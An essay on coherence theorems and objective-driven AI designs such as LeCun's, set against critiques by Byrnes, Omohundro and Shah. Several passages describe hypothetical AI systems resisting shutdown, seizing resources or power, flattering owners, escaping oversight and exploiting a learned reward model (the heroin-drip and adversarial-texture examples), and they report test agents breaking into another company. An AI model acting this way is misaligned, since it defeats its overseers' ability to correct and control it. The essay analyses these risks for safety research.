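# Does building an objective into an AI system settle the debate over coherence theorems?

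## The coherence argument and systems built around a cost function

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. They link whether an agent's preferences are consistent to whether it needlessly gives up things it values. Their central concept is expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numbers an agent assigns to an action's possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average.

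Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used coherence arguments to predict that capable AI systems will end up behaving as expected-utility maximizers, however they are built. Critics reply that no theorem shows a trained system must behave this way. Some researchers have proposed systems with an objective built in from the start, which search at run time for the actions whose predicted results score lowest on an explicit cost function. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, so such a system looks like a utility maximizer by construction, and the debate over whether AI systems will become utility maximizers seems moot for it. Whether it is moot depends on what the coherence argument claims and what these designs contain.

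### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem behind most coherence arguments is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes. A coin flip for a pizza is a lottery, and so is a pizza for certain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that recruits mathematicians to the field, gives the version for a finite set of outcomes, with four axioms:

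- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N. Preferences therefore never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N with enough L in it still beats M, and some gamble with enough N in it still loses to M. Tiny changes in probability cause no abrupt reversals.
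- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any preferences satisfying all four there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome ω, such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(ω)·u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)·u(ω).

Each side is an expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of the probability the lottery gives to an outcome times the number for that outcome. The function is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant or adding a constant. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by such a sum satisfies the four axioms. This is a representation theorem, meaning that it proves that preferences of a certain kind can be described as maximizing something.

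The proof shows that the agent's preferences can be described by a utility function, but not that the agent has any such number inside it. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If Robert never passes up a way of saving more lives with the same money, his spending will fit some constant price per life (setting aside options too large for the budget), even if he would be ashamed to name one. Suppose he takes every option that costs less than $500,000 a life and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Unlike Robert's price, an engineered cost function is written down by someone, and the machine computes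 with it. Whether computing with a number gives a machine preferences that obey the four axioms is a separate question.

The theorem contains no trades and no losses either. The connection with loss comes from a second kind of argument, the money pump: a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Take an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No numbers fit these tastes, because onion's number would have to exceed pineapple's, pineapple's would have to exceed mushroom's, and mushroom's would have to exceed onion's. Now let a trader sell swaps at a penny each. The agent starts with a mushroom slice and pays a penny for pineapple, a second penny for onion and a third for mushroom. It holds the slice it began with and is three cents poorer, and its preferences recommend going round again.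 (In Yudkowsky's own telling the trader charges only for the first swap, so a lap costs one cent.)

By trading in a circle, the agent has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. It could have kept the slice and the money. Yudkowsky says the argument does not require anyone's taste in pizza to be worth a penny, because it works as well with a stronger preference, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. He adds that although the penny merely changes hands, the time spent moving slices is lost to everyone.

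That loop violates Transitivity. Violations of Independence are harder to spot, and ordinary people commit them. Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment in which most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is set at zero, as the theorem allows, the first preference requires u($1M) > 0.9·u($5M). The second requires 0.45·u($5M) > 0.5·u($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9·u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first. The second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads, so reversing the preference violates Independence.

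A trader can also make money from this inconsistency. He shows the subject a switch with two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90% chance, and sets it to A. He says he will flip a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets whichever option the switch selects. Before the flip, her choice is between the 50% and 45% gambles, and she prefers the 45% gamble, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Her choice is now between the certain million and the 90% chance, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A. She has lost two cents and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, she would have lost one cent.

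Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that demonstrations like these are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one. For an actual theorem, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### From exploitable agents to advanced AI

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, brought this material to bear on machines. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems able to rewrite themselves would converge on an architecture taken from von Neumann's work in economics. He gave the short form of the argument in a conference talk of March 2008, of which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published the transcript. With the steps laid out separately, it goes like this:

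1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is open to exploitation: other agents, or mere circumstances, can lead it into dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

Omohundro's first step relies on what he calls the expected utility theorem. He defines exploitation as losing resources without any compensating benefit by the system's own values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles until the fuel runs out. Omohundro reads more into the theorem than von Neumann and Morgenstern put there, since their axioms do not mention exploitation. The link to exploitation has to come from money-pump arguments, and critics have attacked the argument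 at that point, above all over Completeness.

Omohundro's second step concerns the pressures that push agents toward rational behavior. In a market, he argues, adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money, and competing species do something similar in nature. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that inspects its own code can also remove weaknesses that no competitor has found, so Omohundro expects self-improvement to push harder toward rational behavior than markets or evolution do. But he adds that the machine has an incentive to fix a weakness only if the repair doesn't use too many resources. A system with limited computing power might therefore reasonably leave many inconsistencies alone.

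Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a machine is much more capable than we are, we will not be able to see the mistakes it still makes, so it will look to us as if it had a coherent preference ordering. This conclusion is weaker than Omohundro's because it only predicts how the machine will appear to humans, and Yudkowsky offers it as a default for thinking about advanced systems rather than a proof. Levine is even more cautious. He writes that competition "may" select for agents that a utility function models well, and he considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture.

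People in AI safety care about the conclusion because of what Omohundro inferred from it. He claimed that a chess-playing robot, unless its makers design it very carefully, would resist being unplugged, copy itself to other machines and try to seize resources, since a robot that is switched off can't win games. Omohundro begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it. The robot's resistance follows from its having a goal about future chess games. Coherence is a separate reason to expect that the robot will pursue the goal consistently and guard it against change.

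Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In his account, a messy system arrives at an explicit objective by modifying itself, whereas some engineers would build one in from the start.

### LeCun's design, part by part

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta. It describes machines that learn how the world works mainly by watching it and then use that knowledge to plan, though most parts of the design were left unbuilt. LeCun later named the approach in the title of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). An objective-driven architecture picks actions at run time by searching for those whose predicted results minimize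 an explicit cost.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules, including the cost. Only one of the cost's two parts learns, so it helps to distinguish them.

Perception turns sensor readings x into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x), keeping only what is relevant to the task. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the state that follows an action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). These states are abstract summaries, so a prediction about a falling cup can leave out the cup's pattern. LeCun also wants the world model to produce several plausible futures when the future is uncertain.

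The intrinsic cost, IC, is one half of the cost module. It takes a real or predicted state and returns a number for the agent's immediate "discomfort". For a robot, LeCun suggests terms that penalize excessive force on its limbs, dangerous heat and a low battery, and terms that drive it to stand up, explore or seek human company. Engineers choose the terms, and learning doesn't change them. LeCun insists on this because he fears a trainable intrinsic cost would let behavior collapse or drift toward something bad.

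The critic, TC, is the learned half, and it estimates the future intrinsic cost from a given state. To train it, the system looks up a past state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error between IC(s[τ+δ]) and TC(s[τ]). Without a critic, a robot that can simulate only ten seconds ahead could not plan a trip to a charger a minute away. No ten-second plan recharges the battery, so the intrinsic cost alone does not favor setting off. A critic that has learned that positions near the charger tend to precede a full battery assigns a lower estimated cost to the first steps toward it.

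The actor generates candidate sequences of actions and searches among them. Short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs, and supplies the critic's training data. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. One of its levers is the cost itself, because each half is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s),

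and the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. The intrinsic terms are therefore immutable while their relative importance is not. LeCun sees the danger, and warns that elaborate adjustment of the intrinsic weights could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, safety terms included. He prefers to leave most of the flexibility to the critic. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal, and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

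With the parts in place, the planning rule is short. Given an observation x and a horizon of T steps, choose the actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimize

F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[0] = Enc(x) and s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

LeCun calls the use of this rule Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow, deliberate "System 2". The perception module estimates the current state, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total. Because every module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost and follow that slope downward. Where the slope is unhelpful, it can use methods such as tree search instead. When the search settles, the agent carries out only the first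 action or first few actions, observes the world again, and replans. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control with a receding horizon, and have used its basic ingredients since the 1950s.

According to LeCun's paper, the design differs from classical control because both the world model and the cost function are learned. Dawid and LeCun's lecture notes on the same proposal, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), mention only a learned world model, and contrast the design with reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and reward, because here the cost function is known. Each account is right about part of the cost, since the critic is learned and the intrinsic cost is known. The argument that the objective is explicit therefore applies only to the intrinsic cost, and in a long task much of what steers the planner may come from the critic.

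The formula above also assumes that each action has one predictable result. When the world model predicts several possible futures, LeCun would sample among them and choose the plan with the lowest average cost, or the best combination of average and variance to limit risk. His 2024 slides also allow planning for the worst case. Of these criteria, only the plain average has the form of an expected utility on its face. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. With k possible values for the unknown at each step, there are kᵗ possible futures after t steps, so the system has to prune them.

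Mode-2 ties up the agent's only world model, so the agent can deliberate about only one thing at a time. LeCun therefore adds Mode-1 for routine work, named after Kahneman's fast "System 1". In Mode-1 a network called the policy maps the state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), with no prediction or cost calculation. To train the policy, the system runs Mode-2 on a task, records the optimized actions ǎ[t], and adjusts the policy to reduce a measure of the difference D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])). The result is an amortized policy, which needs little computation to choose an action because the search was done during training. The agent may hold many such policies, each for its own range of tasks, and may also use one to give a Mode-2 search a good starting point.

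Although LeCun's type of agent is called "objective-driven", it minimizes its cost at the moment of action only in Mode-2. In Mode-1, it approximates the actions that minimizing the cost would have produced in situations like those it trained on.

### Three questions inside "moot"

Someone who calls the coherence debate moot for such a machine may mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

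One question is representability, meaning whether there is a single utility function whose expectation the system's choices maximize. If the function may range over complete histories, including every action of the system, one always exists, because we can assign 1 to the histories in which the system acts as it in fact does and 0 to all the others. Such a function fits a system that twitches at random as well as it fits a chess engine, and it predicts nothing. The claim has content when the function must range over outcomes, such as where a parcel ends up, or over single steps. LeCun's rule adds up costs over T predicted states, so each Mode-2 plan minimizes a definite quantity over a definite window. But the agent executes only the first action of each plan, so its behavior over a day consists of the first actions of thousands of different plans. The formula does not imply that this whole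 sequence of actions maximizes one function over outcomes.

A system can be representable as a utility maximizer without pursuing future outcomes. A program that always gives the most polite reply available maximizes a utility function over single replies, but the later effects of a reply play no part in its choice. A Mode-2 planner selects actions by their predicted consequences, explicitly up to the horizon and through the critic's estimates beyond it. Omohundro derived his robot's resistance to being unplugged from its pursuit of future outcomes, so a person worried about shutdown may care more about this property than about the axioms.

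The remaining question is whether the system is exploitable, meaning that a series of choices, each acceptable to it at the time, can lead it into a dominated strategy. The subjects of the Allais experiment show that this is different from whether it pursues outcomes. They pursue future money, yet no utility function over the prizes represents their choices, and the trader with the switch takes two cents from them. Some critics of the coherence argument hold that an agent with incomplete preferences can fail representability and still avoid every dominated strategy. For a machine with an explicit cost, the phrase "worse by its own standards" is also ambiguous. The standard might be the intrinsic cost summed over the machine's whole working life, the total that includes the critic's estimates, or that same total under the configurator's current weights. A trade can be a loss by one of these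 standards and a gain by another.

Poor results alone do not show that an agent is incoherent. Levine uses a delivery drone to separate goals from beliefs. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a friendly goal is still dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, since it will set the pizza down in traffic. Both the bomber and the drone with the bad map may maximize expected utility perfectly, because the four axioms do not restrict what an agent values or require its probabilities to match the world. Yudkowsky makes the point about values with pizza toppings. Three toppings have at least six consistent rankings, and the argument against circular preferences favors none of them.

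An incoherent drone, by contrast, might prefer the north depot to the east one, the east to the south, and the south to the north, and fly between them until its battery died, even with an accurate map and a harmless errand. The test is whether the agent could have foreseen the loss from the beliefs it had. An agent that buys a swap because it does not know what the trader will offer next may lose its penny through ignorance. If it knows all the offers in advance and still pays its way back to the start, the fault lies in its preferences or in how it acts on them.

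In LeCun's design the three faults would mostly have different sources. False beliefs would come from perception or the world model, and a bad goal from the intrinsic cost the engineers wrote. Incoherence would have to come from the way the parts combine: a critic whose estimates contradict one another, a policy that departs from the planner it imitates, or weights that change between plans. Correcting the drone's map or giving it a kinder goal would not stop it from flying in circles, since it could circle among three hospitals as easily as among three depots.

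## The view that a built-in cost settles the question

Omohundro inferred the preferences of an advanced AI from the losses an incoherent agent would suffer. An engineer can instead read the code of a system that computes a cost for each plan it considers. If the system is a maximizer by design, it hardly matters whether a theorem shows that it would have had to become one.

This argument that the debate is moot is a reconstruction. Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes each rely on parts of it and draw opposite conclusions about safety, but neither states it in terms of the axioms.

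### One number for every plan

In LeCun's Mode-2, the planner gives each candidate sequence of actions a total cost F, predicted from the current state over the next T steps. Suppose a delivery robot compares a plan that goes down a corridor with one that crosses a yard. If the corridor costs 4.2 and the yard 4.7, the robot prefers the corridor. If both cost 4.2, it is indifferent. These are the only possible cases, because two numbers are either equal or one is smaller. The scoring therefore satisfies Completeness over all T-step plans from that state. It also satisfies Transitivity, because if the corridor costs no more than the yard, and the yard no more than the stairs, then the corridor costs no more than the stairs.

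Completeness is the hardest axiom to establish with exploitation arguments. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for practising law would lead her to choose law, but she may well remain as torn as before. If an agent with gaps like this in its preferences can still avoid every dominated strategy, as some critics hold, the threat of loss gives it no reason to close them. This objection doesn't apply to the robot, because its built-in cost ranks any two plans. If its two plans tie at 4.2 and a newly polished floor lowers the corridor's cost to 4.19, it takes the corridor.

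The robot's preferences have no gaps because its designers add all the costs into one number. Suppose they had kept battery use and collision risk as two separate numbers, and the robot preferred one plan to another only when it was at least as good on both and better on one. A corridor that saves battery but is full of people would then be neither better nor worse than the empty yard, and saving a little more battery would not change that. LeCun's weighted sum removes the gap by fixing how much extra risk a given saving in battery is worth. Whoever sets the weights makes the robot's preferences complete, whether or not the weights are sensible.

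The result covers only plans of one length, from one state, under one world model and one set of weights. It doesn't cover Continuity or Independence, which concern lotteries, and planners of this kind can depart from expected utility when they face uncertainty or make a series of decisions. Even in a single decision, the scores satisfy the axioms the result does cover, but the choices may not. A search that follows the slope downward may settle on a plan with a cost of 4.2 without ever examining one with a cost of 3.9, and a different first guess may lead it to a different plan.

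### A reward in training and a cost in action

Much of the coherence debate concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the number that engineers specify, the reward, has a different role. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, described that role in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, an algorithm runs the network, records the reward and adjusts the network's weights to make the computations that led to high reward more likely to happen again. The finished network need not represent reward or choose actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Turner concludes that we should not assume a trained agent wants its reward, and that treating a reward function as the agent's utility function is a mistake.

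Turner's warning against reading a goal off the reward function applies to a policy that runs without that function, but not to a planner whose cost function helps to produce every action it takes. For example, engineers might train one cleaning robot with a reward for every can it drops in a bin, then run it on the resulting network alone. A second robot might be a Mode-2 planner whose cost is the number of cans on the floor. If an engineer deletes the first robot's reward code, it will clean exactly as before, since its weights haven't changed. If she flips the sign of the second robot's cost, it will start scattering cans. LeCun's Mode-1 policies are like the first robot, because changing the cost would not affect their behavior until someone retrained them.

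LeCun draws a similar distinction between language models and planners. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a pure language model does no search when it produces an answer, whereas a system with a world model can use optimization to find actions that reach a specified target state. In some newer systems, a language model produces many candidate answers and a separate network rates them, which LeCun regards as a very primitive form of search. The argument from scoring applies to these systems too, because a rater that gives each candidate one number ranks all of them, though the number comes from a learned network and not from an objective that anyone wrote down.

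### LeCun's conclusion: such machines are steerable

LeCun put his position most strongly in a February 2026 post, reproduced in the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He was answering Yoshua Bengio, who had recommended AI systems that make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun instead wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", with safety guardrails among those goals. He agrees with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

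His Harvard slides show how this would work. LeCun divides the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which apply to every state along the way and which nobody may alter. If the two simply add up, the planner minimizes

F = Task(s[T]) + Guard(s[1]) + … + Guard(s[T]).

Long tasks use several planners stacked in levels. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level plans in large steps, and its cost is the distance to Paris. Its plan begins with reaching the airport, so the level below uses distance to the airport as its cost and plans to go down to the street and catch a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level. To steer the machine, a user changes the objective at the top, which gives the levels below new targets. LeCun says that the machine "must" respect the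 guardrails, but if engineers add them as costs instead of hard constraints, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh them.

LeCun had already defended the idea of a built-in cost against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee while it is off. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replies that the motive disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. With the first reply, he concedes that the robot has the motive until it delivers the coffee. Bengio argues more generally in *AI Scientists* that a system planning toward the goals people give it may indirectly acquire the goal of preserving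 itself. So LeCun and his opponents largely agree about what a planner with a bad objective would do, but disagree about how hard it is to write a good one.

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was at Meta, LeCun says that hard-wired objectives would make it impossible for a system to produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He grants that someone has to design the guardrails, but thinks this is less difficult than people claim because it resembles writing laws for people. The comparison understates the difficulty, because legislators write for people who mostly already care about one another and about staying out of prison, whereas the planner would optimize only what its cost function measures. In the same interview, LeCun calls AI safety a complicated engineering problem that the field hasn't begun to solve because it lacks a good design to work on. In his slides, he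 proposes approaching alignment through trial and error and testing in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a system away from the outside world.

The slides also list learning cost modules as an unsolved problem. The method LeCun has in mind gives a low cost to observed behavior that engineers want the machine to copy. If it worked, the engineers would not have to write down everything they care about. But that part of the objective would then be a trained network, so they could no longer read the objective from the code.

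The forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* bases its claim on a sentence in LeCun's 2022 paper. LeCun writes there that in most reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward, so the reward is an unknown function. He is describing other systems. In his own design, the intrinsic cost is a module inside the agent, and the planner can evaluate it for any state it imagines. He doesn't discuss in that sentence how hard such a module would be to write.

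LeCun has not changed his mind since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes. He says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. That may be right, but if those agents did what people asked and still broke into another company, then building machines that can do only what people ask is not much of a safeguard. He also plans to align his own systems by testing them in sandboxes.

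### Byrnes's conclusion: the danger needs no theorem

The same architecture alarms Byrnes, who specializes in the safety of AI systems that plan with a learned world model. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) takes the architecture seriously as a route to powerful AI and asks what exactly would go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper makes this module the source of the agent's basic drives, but describes its contents in a few sentences and gives no code for it.

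Byrnes begins with three drives that LeCun does mention: hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent's cost rises as its battery runs down, and it can foresee that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. It might flatter its owners or find a way to charge itself without permission. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to make sure that nobody can hurt it. A curious agent has a reason to escape people who might give it nothing interesting to do.

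This is the danger that Omohundro described, but Byrnes argues for it without using any axiom or money pump. He assumes only a planner that predicts the results of its actions and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and LeCun's paper describes one. He thinks dropping the three drives would not help much, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

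He then considers whether people could treat their machines well, as a good employer would. Byrnes says this works with most humans because they also have built-in motives to be kind and follow norms. A sociopath gets hungry and feels pain like anyone else, but will not reliably return kindness, and may act kind only while it is useful. The machine would therefore need to value kindness as an end in itself, and someone would have to build that into the intrinsic cost.

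LeCun suggests doing so with terms that reward the agent for human company, praise and joy, and penalize it for human pain. The paper doesn't explain how to compute these terms, so Byrnes works out a version. In his version, engineers record video from the robot and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is in pain or is praising the robot. They combine the ratings into one score, train a network to predict the score from any frame, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

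Suppose the agent straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they thank it over and over. The frozen network could give this top marks for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. He doesn't claim that a high score is enough to make the agent want this, and he remarks that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would feel good.

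His technical explanation is that two learned components have to generalize to situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network has to score scenes that its human raters never saw, and the critic has to estimate the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Ordinary machine learning already struggles with this, and the agent's own search makes it worse. An agent that enjoys films of happy people and can edit them may find a strange texture that pushes the network's score far above anything a real scene could produce. When it considers a huge range of plans, it will also tend to choose ones that look very good because the critic badly underestimates their cost.

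Byrnes thinks some intrinsic cost probably exists that would make a brain-like system kind, because humans are sometimes kind, though he calls that argument far from airtight. In the discussion below his essay, he guesses that the human equivalent would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that nobody knows what the lines are. LeCun thinks of the objective as something like a legal code that engineers can improve by trial and error, but Byrnes would halt the rest of the research program until someone finds a cost that makes the system kind.

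#### A fixed cost with changing inputs

One commenter objected that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost receives the abstract state produced by perception and the world model, not video as Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes answered that this might make it easier for the frozen network to generalize, but would make the rating harder, because the state would mix facts about the scene with how the machine happens to be thinking about it. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the correct rating might depend on which of the two the machine is attending to, and a human rater could not easily tell.

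He also said he was confused about how LeCun meant to deal with a further difficulty. The intrinsic cost is supposed to be immutable, but the perception module and world model keep learning, so the meaning of their outputs can change. The cost of a situation x is IC(s), where s = Enc(x), and engineers can lock IC while leaving Enc free to learn. Suppose that at first the seventh number in the state stands for heat near the robot's arm, and IC penalizes high values of it. If after a month of learning that number stands for the brightness of the room, the same locked function will make the robot avoid bright rooms instead of heat.

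At any moment, the robot would still rank all its plans completely and transitively. Over the month, though, its preferences between actual situations would have changed without anyone editing the objective. "Built-in" therefore has to cover more than the cost function. The part of the system that interprets the world for the cost function must also stay fixed, or change only in ways the cost function can adjust to.

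The same commenter proposed a remedy along those lines. He treated immutability as a matter of degree, with a fixed module being one that learns very slowly, between versions of a product. Engineers could also slow down the world model so that the intrinsic cost, the interpretability tools and the people living with the system could keep up with its changes. He thought the high-level parts might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would probably keep the cost pointing at the right things, but LeCun wants machines that learn how the world works, and a machine would have trouble doing that if its main concepts could change only twice a decade.

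Another commenter doubted that the labels on the modules mean much, because training might lead the actor and the critic to develop partial world models and planning abilities of their own, and the actor might end up minimizing something other than the critic's estimate. Byrnes wasn't sure what the commenter meant. He thought that exotic failures, such as a world model that contains a hidden planning agent, were quite unlikely in systems of this kind and that engineers could mitigate them. He was worried about a more ordinary failure, which he considers central, in which the planner, critic and world model all work as intended and together produce a plan to kill us. If he is right, an engineer could remove every incoherence from the system and still have this problem.

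### What current systems minimize

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris company. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion and hopes to sell systems for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In a statement quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, the company promises "controllable and safe" systems. It has not announced a product. In September, its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to a TechCrunch report cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

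Published research gives a better idea of what an objective looks like in practice. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, controls a robot arm. An operator gives it a picture of the result she wants, such as a cup on a particular spot. A learned encoder turns both the picture and the camera's current view into lists of numbers. The system predicts the list that would follow from each candidate sequence of actions, and looks for the sequence that minimizes

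F = ‖ŝ[T] − Enc(goal picture)‖₁,

where ŝ[T] is the predicted state at the end of the plan and the bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It carries out the first action, looks again and replans. LeWorldModel, a much smaller system that LeCun published with colleagues in 2026, plans in simulated environments in nearly the same way. Its cost is the sum of the squared differences.

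Both systems therefore rank all their candidate plans by a single number, as the reconstructed argument requires. They are also steerable in the sense that a new picture gives them a new goal. But each cost is a distance between two outputs of a trained encoder, so what counts as success depends on what the encoder has learned to record. For example, if the encoder ignores the pattern on a cup, putting the wrong cup in the right place counts as complete success.

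The encoder does not drift in the way that worried Byrnes, because neither system keeps learning while it works. Neither cost has a term for hunger, pain, curiosity or human welfare. The systems also have no critic and no guardrail objective of the kind LeCun relies on for safety. They lack the module that he and Byrnes disagree about.

LeCun's newest work is also about prediction. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku on predicting what would have happened if an agent had acted differently under the same conditions. An example is where a boat pushed off course by an unseen current would have ended up in that current if it had steered another way. The preprint includes a proof that an ordinary world model, trained only on what actually happened, lacks the information to answer such questions, however much data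 it has. Under certain conditions, the new method recovers the answer by combining the observed outcome with the model's predictions for the other actions. In four physics simulators, it raised the share of the variation in these hypothetical outcomes that the model could account for from 38–46% to 86–96%. A planner with this ability could tell a bad decision from bad luck, provided its cost function correctly identified which outcomes were bad.

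## The view that what the objective scores matters more than coherence

A cost function can rank a robot's plans by the distance to a goal, the heat in the motors or the number of times the robot waves. Robots with these three cost functions would behave very differently. Some writers on AI safety conclude that coherence is the wrong property to look at. In their view, knowing that a system maximizes some function tells us little unless we also know what the function scores.

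### A utility function for any behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the case in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He starts from a policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of events so far, and defines a utility function to match it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it does not.

The policy earns 1 at every step and a policy that acts differently earns less, so the original policy maximizes U. The recipe works for a robot that only twitches, for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and for an agent whose response to each history came from a random number generator. Nobody can exploit these agents, and Shah finds it hard to see them as having preferences.

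This seems to leave von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with no content. Shah explains that most of their axioms concern gambles, whereas in his construction each action leads to one known history. Without gambles, the axioms require only transitive preferences, and an observer can always supply those by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't. The theorem is useful to someone who already has preferences over outcomes and is uncertain what will happen, but it doesn't show that a given machine has such preferences. In the discussion below the essay, Shah agreed that expected-utility maximization constrains a system if we know everything it would do in other circumstances. He still denied that coherence alone, with no assumptions about the world or the utility function, implies any danger from AI.

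The construction needs one repair. A co-author of an earlier paper containing it pointed out that the agent should earn nothing more once it has departed from the policy. Suppose a robot twitches on a table, then falls off at its third twitch and breaks, scoring 3 points in total. If it used its third step to move back to the middle of the table instead, it would miss one point but could then twitch safely until step 100, scoring 99. U as written is higher for moving back, so the robot that falls off isn't maximizing it. If every step after a departure earns 0, moving back scores only 2, so falling off is again the best the robot can do. Shah replied that he had been assuming an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.

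The repair matters because a machine that pursued the unrepaired function would have a reason to stay away from edges. Another commenter worried that a robot that wanted to keep twitching might try to gain resources so that it never broke down. Shah agreed that a superintelligent robot with that aim would be a threat. His robot has no such aim, since it is just a set of motors connected to a random number generator. It doesn't use the utility function, which an observer wrote to describe it. But if engineers gave one of LeCun's Mode-2 planners a cost that rose with every step on which it failed to twitch, they would have built the robot that worried the commenter.

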